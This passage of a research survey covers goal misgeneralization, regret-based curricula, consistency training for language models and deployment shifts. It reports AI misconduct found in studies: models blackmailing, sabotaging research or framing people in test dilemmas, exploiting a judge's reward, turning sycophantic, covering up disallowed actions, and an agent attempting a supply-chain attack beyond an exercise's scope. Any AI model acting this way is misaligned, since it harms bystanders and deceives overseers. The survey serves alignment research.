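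They stayed robust below 1%, but how far below depended on the regret estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. In these mazes, however, a graph algorithm could calculate the best return for each level. ACCEL using exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive $\alpha$ tested.

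The practical alternative is to estimate the best return as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. Suppose the best policy would open three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one now, its estimated regret is zero and its true regret is two, so the adversary drops a level it should keep. This happened in the keys-and-chests maze, where chests are scarce on distinguishing levels and the agent rarely opens many by chance. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary training.

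Another method is to choose levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This doesn't require knowing the best return, but it might overlook the clearest cases of misgeneralization, since a mouse that always misses the cheese when it has been moved never solves those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that researchers haven't studied how this method affects goal misgeneralization.

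Less variety was enough in an earlier CoinRun experiment, where Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's generalization. Their maze experiment suggests that the kind of level used to distinguish the goal from its proxy also matters. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because the agent loses little by going to the corner when the cheese is always nearby.

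Situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one can also arise late in an episode. In one experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

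### A correct reward where the goals differ

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels. Level replay can only reuse levels it has sampled, so it can't help when $\alpha$ is zero. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even then, but only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this limit. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but very different ones elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that are optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. More reward of the same kind doesn't help, because it fits both goals equally well. The designer then needs something besides performance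 to favor the intended goal, such as the architecture's tendency to learn some goals more easily than others.

The reward must also be correct in distinguishing levels, which is harder to ensure when it comes from human judgment. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. The intended goal is to give the true label, and the proxy goal is to give the label the engineer would give. The two goals differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If such code appears in training, the engineer's labels reward the proxy. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that stays optimal under all shifts will predict the evaluator's judgment instead of the truth.

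Minimax regret would make this problem worse. An adversary that measures regret by the engineer's labels would choose code that the agent labels correctly and the engineer doesn't, and would train the agent to agree with the engineer. A reward model that overrates long answers causes the same problem because it gives the wrong reward when a longer answer isn't better. The method is therefore better suited to tasks with a reliable automatic check, such as whether the mouse has reached the cheese.

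### How the order of training shapes a goal

The two theorems concern which goals training permits, not which of those goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young looked for patterns in which goals agents learn, using agents that seek colored shapes in mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

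Shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did, and the cross had the strongest influence of all. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed color instead of shape, going to the gem 89% of the time.

Agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal shared none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's preferences significantly.

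Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each training stage raises the values of the current goal's features by equal amounts until the goal object's value reaches a target, here 1. The table shows an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red diamond.

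| Feature | After red cross | After red diamond | Red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

By the second stage, red already provides half of the target value, so the two features of the red diamond each need to gain only 0.25. If the agent must then choose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it will favor the cross, although it trained on diamonds more recently.

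In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than several alternative models did. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well on the whole dataset, so order accounts for only a small part of the overall variation.

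In these runs, each training maze contained only the current goal object, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value the features of its first goal. This may partly explain why old goals persisted. A second stage that forced a choice between the old goal and the new one might have weakened the old goal more. Brown and Young also used one small network architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the specific preferences may not carry over to other systems, such as language models trained in many stages.

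### A world model does not fix the goal

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that robust agents need a good understanding of their environment, which one might hope would also make them avoid the wrong goal. In the paper's setting, an agent makes a decision whose utility depends on variables in its environment, and causal mechanisms connect those variables. A shift directly changes some of the variables, for example by fixing one at a value or adding a constant to it. A shift can also apply such changes at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain.

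If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, then in almost all environments of this kind, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the utility. For small $\delta$, the error in the model's probabilities grows at most in proportion to $\delta$, and for an optimal agent the model is exact.

The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose action A is better than action B by 1 under one shift, while B is better than A by an unknown amount $g$ under another. An observer applies the second shift with probability $p$ and the first otherwise. An optimal agent switches from A to B when $pg = 1-p$, so a switch at $p = 0.8$ means that $g = 0.25$. By repeating this with many combinations of shifts, the observer can work out the mechanisms, including those behind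 variables the agent never observes.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes most reinforcement learning. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

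The theorem doesn't show that the agent has the right goal because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, it takes the utility function as given. A mouse that reaches the corner quickly in any maze has low regret for the goal of reaching the corner, so with that goal as the utility, the extended theorem would apply to it just as it applies to a mouse that reaches the cheese. Both mice need to model how walls and movements determine where they end up. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't need to model the cheese but may anyway, so finding the cheese in its world model wouldn't show that it pursues the cheese.

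By Richens and Everitt's converse theorem, an accurate causal model is enough to calculate an optimal policy for any utility function that depends on the modeled variables, so the same model can serve the intended goal, the proxy goal or an entirely different one. Low regret under the intended utility across all shifts would rule out a harmful proxy goal, but this is a premise of the original theorem. A designer has to establish it by training and testing in situations where the intended and proxy goals call for different behavior.

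The separation also makes agents harder to predict from the outside. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that has learned the effects of two treatments. Its developers want to predict which treatment it will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. The choice depends on the difference between the expected utilities the AI assigns to the two treatments, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

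| What the developers know about the AI's goal | Possible difference in expected utility |
|---|---|
| It is exactly the health marker they measured | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| It agrees with the marker in at least 90% of cases where the marker indicates health | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Nothing | −1 to 1 |

Even if the developers know the AI's goal, they can't rule out its choosing either treatment, because several world models fit the training data and lead to different choices. Uncertainty about the goal makes its choice even harder to predict. If the developers know nothing about how the goal relates to the marker, they can't infer anything about the AI's choice from its past behavior.

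### When a small goal error costs more

Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and each estimate is wrong by at most $\eta$. In the worst case, it overrates the chosen action by $\eta$ and underrates the best one by $\eta$, so the chosen action is worth at most $2\eta$ less than the best one. This bound is the same whether the errors come from the agent's predictions or its goal, so a goal that is nearly right in every situation is as harmless as an equally accurate world model.

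Proxy goals are nearly right only on average over the training levels. World models can have the same weakness. For example, a mouse trained only in mazes without doors may do badly when it meets one. But experience after training is more likely to correct a world model than a proxy goal. A mouse that wrongly expects an open passage will run into a wall, and if it updates on what it observes, it will stop making that mistake. A mouse whose proxy goal is to reach the corner gets there as it predicted, so its observations give it no reason to change that goal.

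An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows that even feedback about the goal may have no effect. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order alongside a bot that already knew the order. When paired instead with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included the negative rewards. By following the bot competently, it scored much lower than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

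Suppose an agent has a one in five chance of correcting a faulty prediction after each serious mistake the prediction causes. It will make five such mistakes on average. If nothing corrects its goal, an equally serious goal error can recur in every one of 200 decisions. Greater skill widens this gap because it reduces only the prediction errors. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes only accidents.

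This argument holds only if some outcomes are worse than failure. In the two cheese mazes, reward never falls below zero, so a mouse that waits in the corner does no worse than one stuck in a dead end. These experiments can therefore measure how often agents learn the wrong goal, but not how much damage that goal would do.

The argument also assumes that nothing corrects the goal. In another environment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent kept learning while it earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few remained. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover. A prediction error can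 be just as irreversible, for example if an engineer overestimates the strength of a bridge, so goal errors tend to be more harmful than prediction errors but aren't always.

People disagree about how strong this tendency will be in more advanced systems. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that general capabilities usually lower the training loss, while alignment need not. Minimax regret partly addresses this concern, because pursuing the intended goal does lower the loss if training includes enough situations where that goal and a proxy call for different behaviour, and rewards that behaviour correctly. *Sharp left turn discourse* describes an optimistic argument that an AI robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient can apply that motivation in many situations. The pessimistic reply is that the AI may not have that motivation. The two positions are compatible, since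 a capable agent may keep pursuing its learned goal in many new settings, whether or not that goal is the intended one.

How much of a proxy a designer should keep depends partly on the penalty for a mistake. When the hidden cheese was in one of two places and a wrong first search carried a penalty of 0.5, it was best to search the corner first as long as the cheese was there more than half the time. If the penalty for wrongly searching the corner were 5 and the penalty for the other place stayed at 0.5, the corner would be the better first choice only if the cheese was there in more than about 91% of levels.

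## Making language models behave the same way across contexts

A language model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when a user puts the same request inside a role-play. The intent is the same, but the *context* (the wording, format and surrounding instructions) has changed. Developers would like the model's behavior to depend on the intent alone. Training for this can do harm, because a model can become more consistent by getting worse and some differences in context should change what it does.

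### How a consistency penalty can lower performance

Developers can check some answers much more reliably than others. A simple rule can grade a multiple-choice answer about safety, but grading an open-ended answer usually takes another model, and the model in training can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this difference in reliability causes problems for methods that treat all contexts alike.

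One such method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risk between contexts. Let risk be the negative of expected reward, with $R_a$ for the multiple-choice version of a task and $R_o$ for the open-ended version. V-REx then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the two risks are equal, whether the open-ended answers improved or the multiple-choice answers got worse. The derivative of the objective with respect to $R_a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \lambda(R_o - R_a)\big]$. This is negative when $\lambda(R_o - R_a)$ is above 1, so the objective improves as the multiple-choice answers get worse. If the model earns an average reward of 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.5 on open-ended prompts, this happens for any $\lambda$ above 2.5. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the training on multiple choice without reversing it.

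### Anchor invariance regularization

*Anchor invariance regularization* (AIR), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, applies the penalty to one side only. (It is unrelated to anchor regression, despite the name.) The developer chooses the verifiable version of each task as the anchor $a$, and the penalty is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \big(R_c - \text{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the anchor's current risk as a fixed number, so the penalty does not directly push the model to do worse on the anchor. Performance on the anchor can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt.

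The researchers add AIR to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. A training step works as follows:

1. The developer takes one task, such as a particular harmful request, and samples both anchor and open-ended versions of it.
2. The model writes three answers to each prompt. A rule grades the answers to the anchors, and a judge model grades the others.
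3. For the main update, GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. AIR calculates the gap between the average rewards on the anchors and on an open-ended version, and uses it to adjust the probabilities of the open-ended answers.

The extra loss for $N$ open-ended answers $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$, with rewards $r_i$, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar r_{\text{anchor}} - \bar r_{\text{open}})\, r_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

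which the developer multiplies by $\lambda$ and adds to the GRPO loss. If the averages are 0.9 on the anchors and 0.5 on the open-ended version, the term raises the probability of open-ended answers in proportion to their reward. If the averages are the other way round, the term lowers the probability of the open-ended answers, and lowers it most for those with the highest rewards.

Wang and colleagues intend the second case to stop the model from exploiting the judge. But a model can also earn a high open-ended reward by being good at the task. A model that explains its refusals well but misreads multiple-choice questions would become somewhat worse at explaining them. AIR prevents performance on the reliable prompts from falling to match the others, but it can still reduce performance on the open-ended ones.

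### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and grade-school mathematics. They used different models and procedures to write the prompts for the out-of-distribution tests. GPT-4.1, a stronger judge than the one used in training, scored the open-ended answers.

The main measure is *group accuracy*, the share of tasks for which a model gets every version right. This is demanding because a model that is right 90% of the time on each of five independent versions gets all five right only 59% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the out-of-distribution safety prompts correctly but got every version right for only 26% of the tasks.

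The table gives group accuracy in percent. All three models trained on the same groups of prompts.

| Test | GRPO alone | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, in-distribution | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 |
| Moral reasoning, in-distribution | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 |
| Mathematics, in-distribution | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 |
| Average, in-distribution | 56.69 | 34.42 | 69.40 |
| Safety, out-of-distribution | 13.73 | 8.82 | 60.78 |
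| Moral reasoning, out-of-distribution | 14.71 | 3.68 | 47.79 |
| Mathematics, out-of-distribution | 40.71 | 42.48 | 61.06 |
| Average, out-of-distribution | 23.05 | 18.33 | 56.54 |

On average, AIR raised group accuracy by 12.71 percentage points in distribution and 33.49 points out of distribution, which Wang and colleagues describe as a gain in consistency. V-REx did much worse than GRPO alone on the in-distribution safety and moral tests but only slightly worse on mathematics. This fits the theory, since a rule can grade most of the mathematics prompts and the gap in reliability is smaller. AIR also helped when the researchers replaced GRPO with GSPO, a variant that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. The out-of-distribution average rose from 30.22% to 54.77%, although mathematics fell by 3.5 points.

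AIR made the model more stable but not invariant. Average group accuracy still fell by 12.9 points between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, compared with 33.6 points for GRPO alone. A stronger penalty wouldn't have helped, since accuracy was best with $\lambda$ around 0.0008 to 0.001 and declined at much larger values. This may be because a strong penalty suppresses cues that the model needs for a particular version of a task.

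Deciding which cues should affect a model's response is harder in deployment than in these tests. A nurse using hospital software and an anonymous user may ask about lethal doses in the same words, and developers have to decide whether the setting is irrelevant or evidence of the user's intent. The safety tests used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so they wouldn't detect whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests that look similar.

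Wang and colleagues also tried AIR with a deliberately bad reward, which gave full marks to any open-ended answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". They still graded the anchors properly. The model trained with GRPO alone soon earned nearly perfect rewards but scored badly with a reliable judge. The model trained with AIR also earned the false reward, but the judge scored it much higher. The loss doesn't fully explain this result, because once both kinds of prompt earn full reward, the gap between them is zero and the extra term has no effect. AIR may have slowed the exploitation early on, while the model was still learning from the anchors.

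### Keeping alignment while teaching a new skill

AIR requires a checkable version of every task. Developers often want to teach a model a skill without changing the model's other behavior, but have only a little alignment data, on topics unrelated to that skill. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven methods for teaching the skill under these conditions, in two settings.

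In the first setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They wanted to confine the bad behavior to medicine. The setting represents cases where a behavior is useful in one context and dangerous elsewhere. The alignment data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

In the second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users either asked for an answer or proposed one for the model to confirm, and every proposal was correct. The data therefore had no cases that distinguished the intended goal, "give the right answer", from the proxy goal, "agree with the user". After training, the model more often confirmed wrong answers that it could have corrected, even on capital cities and medicine. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting users' mistakes about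 capital cities.

The seven methods were:

- mixing the alignment data into the training data, with or without extra weight
- penalizing the KL divergence between the new model and the original one on the alignment data
- keeping the model's internal representations of the alignment data close to the original ones
- removing from each task update the part that lies along the gradient for the alignment data
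- direct preference optimization on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto a subspace derived from the model's earlier alignment training
- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment data in separate subspaces

In the medical setting, every method involved a tradeoff between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. Mixing in the alignment data without extra weight slightly reduced general alignment. Giving the data extra weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the task less well. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best tradeoffs, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its tradeoff further. In the sycophancy setting, removing part of the gradient worked best and the KL penalty was also promising, but results varied so much over six training runs that the ranking is uncertain.

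The KL penalty works better than mixing, probably because it uses each example more fully. Ordinary training on 300 answers rewards the model for reproducing those answers, which it can do by memorizing them. The KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for many possible continuations with the original model's. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, it applies only to the alignment data, so the model is freer to change on the task. The penalty works only if the original model already behaves well.

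The protection also depends on the topic of the alignment data. Only corrections of mistakes about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced this dependence in a toy task, where a model learned to color points according to a rule and a trigger word. They then retrained it to swap the colors when the trigger word described a positive emotion, and its accuracy on all other categories of trigger words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on little besides that word. Adding five words from one category could also restore accuracy on others, but negative emotions were the hardest category to recover.

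### Training on test-like cases and training on reasons

Because alignment data can never cover every situation, developers need to know which kinds of data generalize best to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it acts as an agent and can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

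| Additional training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

For the first dataset, the researchers generated dilemmas that resembled the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. For the second, they added an instruction that encouraged the model to consider its values, then deleted it before training. Both datasets showed the right actions, so the larger effect of the second probably came from the reasoning in its responses. In the advice dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma, and Claude gives a considered response in line with its constitution,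 Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and act.

The advice dataset also gave the best result on an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior on held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A low rate of misbehavior on the original tests was therefore misleading once developers had trained on similar cases.

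Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set with many of these stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents didn't target the dilemmas in the tests. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

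Another experiment changed the context of harmful requests but left the users' messages unchanged. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied. Including these versions in training produced a small but significant improvement in the agentic tests. This is the kind of deliberate variation needed under Kostin and colleagues' theory, since the context changed for reasons unrelated to the request.

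### Where alignment training still fails to carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cyber exploits against real people and systems, and models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

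The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data carries over much better than other data, so training can still fail to carry over. A blackmail rate of 19% is far from zero, and their results include two examples of narrow change. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its values depending on whether it was asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. A name should not affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so at least some of the good behavior depended on an unstable feature.

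OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. These results may differ from Anthropic's because of the later training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning environments that targeted harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI used reasoning training.

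Training a model to correct a specific failure can also improve its behavior in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, with little loss of general capability. But each method targeted one known failure, so this is evidence only that a fix for deception, for example, can reduce deception in new settings. Kutasov and colleagues' audit was a harder test because it covered many kinds of misbehavior.

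### Are reasons a more stable feature?

Teaching reasons might work because reasons apply in more situations than the details of any one case. In the blackmail test, the AI reads emails about an engineer's affair. Learning to leave such emails alone wouldn't help a model decide whether to falsify safety records. If it learned instead to avoid deceiving or coercing people, it could behave well in both cases. A forum essay, *load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis*, suggests a mechanism. It argues that training tends to strengthen both an answer and the motives behind it, so training on an answer given for good reasons would strengthen those reasons.

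Anthropic's results don't establish this explanation. Training on the 85-million-token set of dilemmas, which also contained ethical reasoning, worked as well as training on the advice dataset on the original tests but worse on the audit. So reasons alone were not enough, and the variety or type of situations must have mattered too. The quality of the responses may also have mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping that step raised the misbehavior rate from 1% to 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

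In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of explanations. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave the models identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Such documents could therefore help when two goals fit the training equally well, the problem Friedl and colleagues identified. But a mistaken explanation could also affect behavior in many situations.

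A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same actions with different reasons. One copy might learn not to use private emails as leverage because coercion is wrong, and the other because company policy forbids it. Researchers could test both in a company whose policy allows it. If only the second copy used the emails, its behavior would depend on the reason it had learned. They could repeat the test in less and less familiar situations. A model that relied on a stable feature would misbehave about equally often in all of them, much as a stable predictor has the same error in every environment.

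In some tests, the researchers should also stop the models from writing out their reasoning. A model might behave well only because it has just written an ethical argument, and fail when it has to act without one. Good behavior would be weak evidence if the models recognized that they were being tested.

Measuring a model's internal activity could help, but the measurements need a suitable comparison. Wang and colleagues found that AIR brought the internal representations of different versions of a task closer together, reducing their average distance to the group's center from 86.47 to 71.54. They interpret this as the model recognizing the shared intent. But the distance would also shrink if the model had become worse at telling prompts apart in general. To rule that out, researchers would need to check that requests with similar wording but different intents remain far apart.

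## Whether deployment shifts for advanced AI stay bounded

Partial stability protects a system only up to a chosen shift size, so a designer who relies on it needs a reason to expect deployment shifts to stay within that size. Such a reason is hard to find for advanced AI. More capable systems can take actions that never appeared in training, and they change the people whose behavior they predict. Many can also tell a test from real use, and they increasingly work alongside other agents that influence them. Developers can limit or measure some of these shifts, but several of their methods depend on learning from mistakes, which doesn't work if the first serious mistake is permanent.

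### Actions that no training situation contained

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is an influential early source of the worry about new actions. It considers a trained model that searches for plans and ranks them by its own objective. That objective may be a proxy goal, and the highest-ranked plan outside the training distribution may be nothing like what people want.

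The deployment shift can grow even if users, prompts and tools stay the same, because a more capable model can carry out plans that a weaker one cannot. In the linear theory, a new kind of action is a shift in a direction unseen in training, where even the best achievable risk keeps growing with the size of the shift.

In a 2026 hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services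 the target relies on, against people who had no part in the exercise. A model too weak to attempt such an attack would have passed that part of the test whatever its goals were.

Developers can reply that broad training covers more directions of change in advance, and that capability grows gradually enough for them to correct each version before the next. Suppose a reward model ignores a feature worth one point per unit because the feature never varied in training. If the feature moves by 10 units at once, the squared error rises by 100. If it moves one unit at a time and developers collect new ratings after each step, the first step adds 1, and later steps add almost nothing as long as the feature's effect stays the same. Even if every step brings a new error of the same size, ten steps add 10 in total and never more than 1 at once. Without the corrections, the squared error still rises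 by 100 after ten small steps.

Gradual improvement in a model's skills can produce a sudden change in what it achieves. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 61% of the time. Developers who had seen only the weaker model's attempts might conclude that its successors couldn't complete the attack either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its own risk assessment.

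So the reply is a good argument for frequent testing and correction, which can keep the shift from one version to the next small. But they don't limit the total shift over many versions, and they fail if developers test less often than important new abilities appear.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The policy-induced distribution covers only a model's own outputs, but a deployed system also affects the people who use it or about whom it helps make decisions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

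Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and $\ell$ the loss. The *performative risk* is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Unlike in ordinary worst-case risk, each choice of $\theta$ brings its own distribution. The usual response is to retrain on the data that the last model produced:

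$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that also works for loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants, whose default rates would be 70% and 30% if its predictions had no effect. The interest rate based on a prediction raises the true default rate by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and lowers it by 2 points for every 10 points below. The table shows three possible predictions for the riskier group, and those for the safer group mirror them around 50%.

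| Prediction | Resulting default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own effect) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank starts at 70% and keeps retraining, its predictions go to 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%, which is accurate given the prediction's own effect on defaults. But predicting 83% gives a lower squared error, even though it exaggerates the risk. Exaggerated predictions push risky borrowers toward default and safe ones toward repayment, which makes both groups easier to predict.

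Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call $\mathcal{D}$ *ε-sensitive* if changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. (They measure this by the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.) Two properties of the loss also matter, for which they reuse familiar symbols. The loss must curve upward by at least $\gamma$ in the parameters, and its gradient must change by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Retraining is then certain to converge to a single stable model if

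$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The proof starts with two models that differ by $d$. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients of the next round's loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.5$, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold.

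If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could cause a similar cycle if it predicted a clear road, drivers filled that road, and they all went elsewhere because of the next prediction.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features to get better scores. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when people adjusted their features slightly, but diverged when they adjusted them a lot. Updating the model by one small gradient step each round also settled when people responded weakly, even though every case tested was outside the limit within which the researchers'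 theorem guarantees this.

The best reply to the worry about performative shifts is that developers who know $\varepsilon$ can limit each shift by limiting how much they change the model. But they have to learn $\varepsilon$ from deployment, and the theorem's curvature condition doesn't generally hold for the parameters of a neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

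Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best one when $\varepsilon$ is small, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. In a simple version, the model has a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the loss is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, and the data is $z = 0.75\,\theta$. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so it approaches 0. The performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

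### Learners that move their own data

The bank's 83% prediction lowers its error partly by changing the borrowers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies whether learning algorithms find such strategies on their own. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by making its users more predictable, as well as by predicting their clicks better.

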